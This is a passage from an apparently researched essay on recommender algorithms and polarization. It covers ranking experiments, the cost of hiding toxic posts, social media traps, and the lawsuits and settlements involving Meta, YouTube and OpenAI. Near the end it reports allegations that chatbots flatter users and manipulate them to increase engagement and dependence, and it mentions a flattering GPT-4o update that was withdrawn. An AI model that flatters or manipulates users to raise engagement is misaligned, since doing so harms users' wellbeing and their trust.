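Only two algorithms significantly reduced polarization. Add News inserted news among people's existing posts. It reduced polarization the most, but it also had the worst effect on people's experience and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered the existing posts. It seems the more promising of the two because it reduced polarization by about as much without significantly harming people's experience.

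Raising constructive posts without lowering toxic ones had about a third of the effect, but Stray and colleagues point out that the difference between these two algorithms could be due to chance. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which announced the results, says that the experiment was too small to rank the five algorithms against each other. If the difference is real, it might mean that hiding hostility matters more than promoting curiosity and compassion, which would fit Piccardi's results.

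Diverse Approval is the closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's main idea, and it had the smallest effect. But it was a weak test of that idea because the algorithm used a language model's estimates of how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post, rather than actual approval from either party. The researchers didn't systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions.

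The researchers had planned in advance to pool the five algorithms, which gave them enough data to detect a small effect. The pooled figure shows whether redesigns of this general kind reduce polarization on average, but it is little help to a company choosing a particular design.

The pooled figures for time are harder to interpret. They match the results for the two reordering algorithms alone to within about a thousandth of a minute, so the other three algorithms seem to contribute almost nothing. A simple average of all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The changes are also larger than they look. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so the published rise is about 11%, and Diverse Approval cut their time there by about a sixth.

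### Who stayed in the study

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but nearly half removed it within a week or never finished the first survey. Of the 9,386 who remained, 3,739 answered the January survey. The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for up to 12,000 participants.

People who left in the first two weeks don't bias the comparison between groups, because nobody's feed had changed yet. Later departures could have biased it if, for example, the people who most disliked political news had left the Add News group, making the added news look better than it was. But people in every group answered the later surveys at similar rates, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of different groups.

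Because of attrition, the results describe people who were willing to keep a research extension on their computers for months for $10, 62% of whom leaned Democratic. The evidence is also weaker outside X. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the changes began, the effect on polarization fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. It stayed at 0.027 when they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week.

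### Whether a whole platform would do better

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who became less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts reached more readers.

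The point about phones is persuasive, because participants spent fewer than nine minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers, and many presumably still saw the usual feed on their phones. Changing the feed on every device would expose people to the new ranking for much longer, although nobody has shown that the effect grows in proportion.

Ranking could change what people write for better or worse, and an experiment on individuals can't measure that effect. A senator's staff might write more thoughtfully, or they might learn what the classifier rewards and post, "As a mother of two, I'm curious why they want to ruin our schools." That post includes a personal story and a question but is still an attack. Ovadya and Thorburn list such "bridging-bait" among their open problems, along with how strongly creators would respond to the new incentive, if at all.

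The method may also reach less of what people now see. The extension left videos and photos without captions in place because it had no text to score. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites Meta's figures showing that posts from friends and followed accounts take up only 17% of time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Recommended videos take up most of the rest. A platform could score the speech and images in those videos, but this experiment gives no evidence of how well that would work.

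### Whether the effect lasts

The announcement describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding". It contrasts them with one-off treatments, such as watching an advert or talking to someone, which narrow the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average but wear off. A platform can leave an algorithm running for years, which makes the treatment permanent, but the effects might fade as people get used to it.

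Stray and colleagues argue that the effect had settled by the time they measured it, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. The January survey came a little over three months after most of the changes and four months after the earliest. However, the published estimate combines the pre-election and January surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing or fading. The researchers also didn't survey people after removing the extension. The results are good evidence that the effect doesn't vanish within days, but they don't show that it lasts for years or builds up.

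### Who decides what is constructive

The formula ranked the furious nurse below the thank-you note because it deducts points for moral outrage. Jigsaw's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to violate the writer's ethical values, which would include anger at a hospital that had covered up deaths. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that even destructive conflict sometimes drives social change. A ranking that calms everyone down could therefore favour people who benefit from the status quo.

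Ranking posts by approval across groups avoids having to judge their tone, but someone still has to choose the groups. Suppose 45% of each party likes a post mocking a small religious minority, and none of the minority does. The post scores 45% if the parties are the only groups, the same as the post about hospitals, but zero if the minority counts as a third group. Ovadya and Thorburn raise this problem of shared prejudice and suggest that bridging may need extra constraints.

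Even the goal of reducing hostility is open to dispute. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one treatment reduced hostility between parties but increased support for political violence. Measuring both effects would reveal the conflict, but somebody would still have to decide which mattered more.

The tools can also fail to measure what their names suggest. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to comment length. Companies can also withdraw them. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Google's comment-scoring service, which supplied the classifiers for the two reordering algorithms, will close on 31 December 2026. Feeds that depend on it will need replacements, which may distinguish outrage from criticism differently.

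Participants in the experiment had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. A platform that tried to change its users' feelings about politics might never ask for their consent. Keeping engagement ranking isn't neutral either, but that only means it needs justifying too. Ovadya and Thorburn would like the people affected to decide, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public deliberate and make recommendations. This would be slow, and a global platform would need different answers in different countries, but the decision would have more legitimacy than one made by a company's engineers.

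Another option is to let each user choose how their feed is ranked. Members of the research team helped build MySky, a Bluesky feed that lets people set how much weight to give constructiveness relative to predicted engagement. It had more than 60,000 users by the end of August, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Letting users choose largely answers the objection about consent, but it gives up much of the social objective. Tom can move the slider all the way to engagement, or never open MySky, and the people he despises have no say in his choice.

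### What users would have chosen

The experiment didn't test reflective alignment, because none of the algorithms learned what participants wanted on reflection and the surveys didn't ask whether people would endorse the change to their feed. The closest questions were about people's experience. Add News reduced polarization while making that reported experience worse, which suggests that social and personal aims can conflict. But someone might find a feed less pleasant and still think it better for them, as readers in Khambatta's experiment did with their ideal articles.

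The extra time on X isn't conclusive either, because some of it may have been unwanted. In January, the researchers could have told participants what the extension did and offered to leave it running. If most people had accepted, that would have shown that they supported the social objective on reflection. If partisans like Tom had refused, a platform would have had to justify the change by its benefits to everyone else.

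## Whether companies would adopt these objectives

If feeds that served people's considered wishes would improve hundreds of millions of lives, some company ought to have made money by building one. Vendrov and Nixon therefore asked why recommenders were not already aligned. Since companies rarely pass up large profits, they reasoned that at least one of three explanations must hold. Aligned recommenders might not be worth much money, or they might be extremely hard to build. The solution might also be a public good, which benefits everyone once it exists, so each company waits for another to pay for it.

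Vendrov and Nixon thought companies had not yet built aligned recommenders probably because the research was both difficult and a public good. They compared the problem to image recognition, where Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough, but invested heavily once the method worked. They expected companies to rush to invest in aligned recommenders too, once someone showed that they were practical and profitable. They therefore thought such systems were inevitable, and guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make them arrive three years sooner.

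This forecast assumes that alignment would be profitable. A new feed could benefit its users greatly and still earn a company less than its current feed, in which case the company would not switch, whatever breakthroughs researchers made.

### Giving up engagement for quality

Companies have good reason to prefer their present rankings. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often. In Twitter's long-running test, users with such feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But the normal rankings in these tests also include measures of quality, so predicted engagement can't explain the whole difference.

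Most platforms give quality substantial weight, even though it often costs them engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which the cost later turned into a gain. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, added a test of notifications after a workshop with experts from 15 platforms:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
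| Facebook removed some quality terms, such as one against clickbait | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| YouTube optimised for watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on Facebook | More time after a year |

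These cases suggest that a patient company would treat its users better than an impatient one. However, participants at the workshop thought that such reversals were rare, and that published accounts exaggerate how common they are because a reversal makes a better story. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants thought reversals were more common in only three areas, one of which was content quality.

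Companies could easily miss the exceptions. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, but on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, a one-week test would capture about 15% of the total and a two-week test about 28%. A company that judged YouTube's change by watch time at three weeks would have abandoned it. Meta's analysts kept the notifications test running for a year because they suspected that satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, according to a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). A large platform runs at least 10,000 tests a year and can't wait that long for each.

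Changes in satisfaction are even harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook rebuilt its ranking around meaningful social interactions, the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by only 0.5%. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". This supports the explanation that alignment is expensive, because a company needs large, long experiments to learn which early signs predict a lasting benefit. Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have run enough of them. Pooling the results would help everyone, so the knowledge is partly a public good, as Vendrov and Nixon supposed.

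But optimising for the long term only partly aligns a company's interests with its users'. A company that maximises retention over two years will remove clickbait that drives people away, but it will keep whatever brings them back against their better judgement. If Ruth would on reflection prefer twenty minutes of gossip to her usual hour, a longer experiment won't make it profitable to help her stop, because the company earns money from every minute she watches.

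### The price of hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) measured what platforms might lose by removing rude and hostile text. The researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and for six weeks a browser extension hid such text from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would otherwise have seen.

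Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 2.3 fewer adverts a day there, a drop of 27%. Twitter showed 6% fewer adverts. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand adverts, Facebook's loss comes to about 65 cents a person over the six weeks. Across three billion users, that adds up to a lot of money, even if most of them bring in less than Americans do.

Advertisers might pay more to appear beside civil posts, but the researchers suspect that the effect would be small. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, many advertisers complained about the posts their adverts appeared beside. The average price of a thousand adverts there fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

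The loss might also shrink with time, since YouTube's watch time took up to three months to recover. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which altered feeds for longer, people spent less time on Facebook but more on X. A six-week loss would discourage a company that decides after two weeks, but it doesn't show that civility would never benefit the company.

Participants who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, which benefited friends and followers outside the experiment. The company that pays for the improvement therefore doesn't collect all of its value, particularly when those people also use other sites. This makes the improvement a public good, like the shared knowledge, and a research breakthrough would not change that.

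Lower engagement doesn't show that users missed the toxic posts. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, which suggests that they click on some things they would pay to avoid. Swearing without hatred did not raise the amount they wanted.

But hiding toxic posts may also harm users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a later experiment with 664 users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations when an extension hid toxic posts for six weeks. They did not rise when a similar share of posts was hidden at random. Loneliness also rose when toxic posts were hidden, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers.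 The researchers think that hiding a friend's furious post also hides what the friend cares about. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look. If they are right, a company that leaves such posts up isn't necessarily putting profit before its users.

### Staying because others stay

People may also use a product that they wish nobody used. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap. Suppose everyone in a student's year arranges parties on Instagram. She dislikes the app but joins so she won't miss them, which adds to the pressure on anyone who hasn't joined.

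The researchers tested for such traps with more than 1,000 American college students, who made choices that could cost or earn them real money. They asked users what payment they would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked what users would pay, or would need to receive, for all participants at their university to leave together:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
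|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

On average, a TikTok user would be $24 better off if everyone left the platform, but $55 worse off if they left alone. This can trap users, since each has a reason to stay even though they would be better off if everyone left. A company that looked only at the $55 would conclude that its users value the product.

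Students are not typical users, and a shared four-week break isn't the same as a world without TikTok. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer such a world, so some of the 60% may just have wanted a rest. Members of the research team have also founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Still, only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without a maps app, which makes it less likely that they were simply complaining about technology in general.

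A trap also weakens the protection that quitting gives users in the two-self model. In the earlier example, the user quit when moreishness passed 5/6, at which point sessions were ten items long. If friends' use of the app makes life away from it lonelier, cutting the value of the alternative from 1 to 0.5 per item, the user stays until moreishness reaches 15/16 and sessions reach twenty items. Each twenty-item visit then leaves the user 10 worse off than the old alternative would have.

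A company can also deepen the trap by making life without its product worse, which Bursztyn and colleagues point out can increase demand. They note that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. A company may gain little from a better feed if its users would lose too much by leaving, so the explanation that Vendrov and Nixon set aside deserves more credit than they gave it.

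### When competition helps

Competition rewards companies for treating users well when users can recognise good treatment and switch without losing much. Web search nearly meets both conditions. In a test that Sigerson and colleagues describe, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant. People worked harder to find what they wanted, lost confidence in the service and came back less often. A search company that cut quality for everyone would presumably lose users to a rival.

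A company that competes less aggressively for attention is at a disadvantage when rivals pick up the attention it gives up. When the browser extension hid toxic posts, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media, where the content was unchanged.

Two hypothetical video apps each hold a user for 45 minutes a day. If one drops the clips that are hardest to stop watching, it falls to 35 minutes and its rival rises to 50. If both drop them, each gets 40. Whatever its rival does, an app gets more time by keeping the clips. The companies wouldn't want a pact to drop the clips either, since both would fall from 45 minutes to 40. But once a court has forced one company to drop them, that company would gain if its rival had to drop them too, because its time would rise from 35 minutes to 40.

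Breaking up a large platform may not help with traps, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that more, smaller networks would weaken them. Letting people reach their friends from a rival service seems more promising, because they could then switch without being left out. The ACCESS Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require this, but earlier versions failed.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Advertising ties a company's income to the time people spend on its product. A free app that helped a user stop after twenty minutes would lose advertising income, even if the user was grateful. A subscription company earns the same whether a user spends twenty minutes or two hours, provided they renew, so it has more reason to care whether they value that time.

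Subscriptions don't remove the problem. Neil Hunt's worry about addicted viewers arose at Netflix, which relied on subscriptions. People decide whether to renew perhaps once a month, so retention is hard to measure in a short test, and companies are tempted to measure viewing instead. People can also renew out of habit or fear of missing out.

The incentives are different for chatbot companies because every answer uses computing power. On a flat subscription, someone who gets an answer and leaves costs the company less than someone who talks for hours. Advertising would reverse this if each message earned more than it cost. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot companies may also face the problem of judging a change by a week of use when they care about the next six months. User approval doesn't always decide what a company keeps, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within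 days even though test users had liked it.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can make it more expensive for companies to optimise for engagement. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. By her account, an addiction to these apps that began in childhood had made her existing psychological problems worse. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

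Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies from responsibility for what other people post. During the five-week trial, the defendants repeatedly objected that the case was straying into content. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

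Meta and YouTube asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Meta says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

One jury, having heard both sides, held the companies partly responsible for harm to one person. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so Meta's point about complexity doesn't contradict the finding. But nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without the apps, and lawyers don't pick their clients at random, so the verdict can't show how many people these products harm, or how badly. It also doesn't single out engagement ranking, since the case centred on other features.

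The verdict still changes the companies' incentives. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand awards of this size would cost $6 billion. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal in that case too.

### Settlements and rules for minors

In August 2026, less than ten days into another trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists the main changes. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can adjust, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will send no push notifications during school hours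 and offer a feed without personalisation.

Keller (2026) explains in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Meta pays about $5 billion of the money only if the states persuade its competitors to make similar commitments. She could find no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals. The arrangement makes sense for a company in the position of the video app that a court has already bound. Under TikTok's later settlement with Alabama, the state received $116.2 million at once and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

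By late 2025, nine American states had passed bills on minors' use of social media and at least 11 more had introduced them, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. Some of the bills require a parent's permission, while others limit algorithmic feeds or data collection. A bill in the US Senate, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would bar children under 13 from social media and ban personalised recommendations for anyone under 17. Australia has banned accounts for under-16s.

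The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes companies explain how their algorithms work and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. A 2024 mission letter on a planned Digital Fairness Act called for action against addictive feeds.

Critics object to these measures on grounds of free speech and privacy. Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026) reports that some critics thought Meta had accepted terms that would be unconstitutional if a law or a court imposed them. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects that the settlement includes age checks. The privacy problem is hard to avoid, because a company that treats teenagers differently has to work out which users are teenagers, and that can mean checking adults too.

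### The suits against OpenAI

State officials are now using similar arguments against chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming among other things that "minors have become addicted to a tool that feigns human compassion", according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Later that month, 42 states demanded records on the company's advertising, how it keeps users engaged and its chatbot's sycophancy, eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports.

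Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with violence or suicide. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. California sued separately in November, calling the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

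OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also says rules should cover the whole industry rather than one company, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the eight October suits rest on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. A company could answer a deception charge by making more modest claims without changing its product, but an unfairness charge could require changes to the design. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what third parties post. Because a chatbot generates its own answers, these suits can probably challenge those answers more directly than Kaley's suit could challenge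 content on social media.

### Removing features or changing the objective

Most of the changes in Meta's settlement restrict features. Such rules are easy to check, for example by testing whether the app opens for a teenager at one in the morning. They can also do good even if the ranking stays the same. In the two-self model, switching off autoplay lowers moreishness. But engineers would still choose whichever ranking held people longest without autoplay, and the videos it selected could restore some of the lost moreishness. Shahid rejects the popular comparison with the 1998 tobacco settlement partly because a platform's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep evolving.

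A rule that makes companies offer a second feed changes the objective only for people who choose that feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2022 finding that 1% to 10% of Twitter's users opted out of its algorithmic feed. A ban on personalised feeds for minors wouldn't depend on users opting out, but it would remove one objective without supplying a better one. When Kalra gave people random posts, those who had previously seen the least toxic content saw about 13 toxic posts in a month, compared with 10 for similar users who kept their personalised feed. A well-designed feed without personalisation needn't be random, but it could also show such users more toxic posts.

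The law could instead require a different objective. Facebook has shown that this is technically possible, at least for one subject. In 2021 it stopped using predictions of whether people would comment on or share political posts as a reason to promote them. The letter that a group of state attorneys general sent to 13 AI companies also draws attention to the objective, because it defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. A company could remove a chatbot's break reminders or add a parental lock without changing that pursuit.

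Enforcing such a rule would be difficult. A ranking formula often has hundreds of terms. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish four places where a company can pursue a goal: company-wide targets, team targets, the tests that decide which changes to launch, and the weights in the formula. A regulator could approve the weights while staff continued to launch whichever version kept people on the platform longest. A law requiring companies to promote certain posts would also invite a stronger free-speech objection than a ban on autoplay, because the government would be choosing between kinds of speech.

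Regulators could require large platforms to keep a random group of users on an alternative ranking for a year and to publish how often users in each group regretted the time they spent. Facebook kept such a group for two years with its quality terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has similarly proposed a public analysis of each algorithm's effects. Companies would still choose their own rankings, but they would have a reason to care about regret even among users who never leave.
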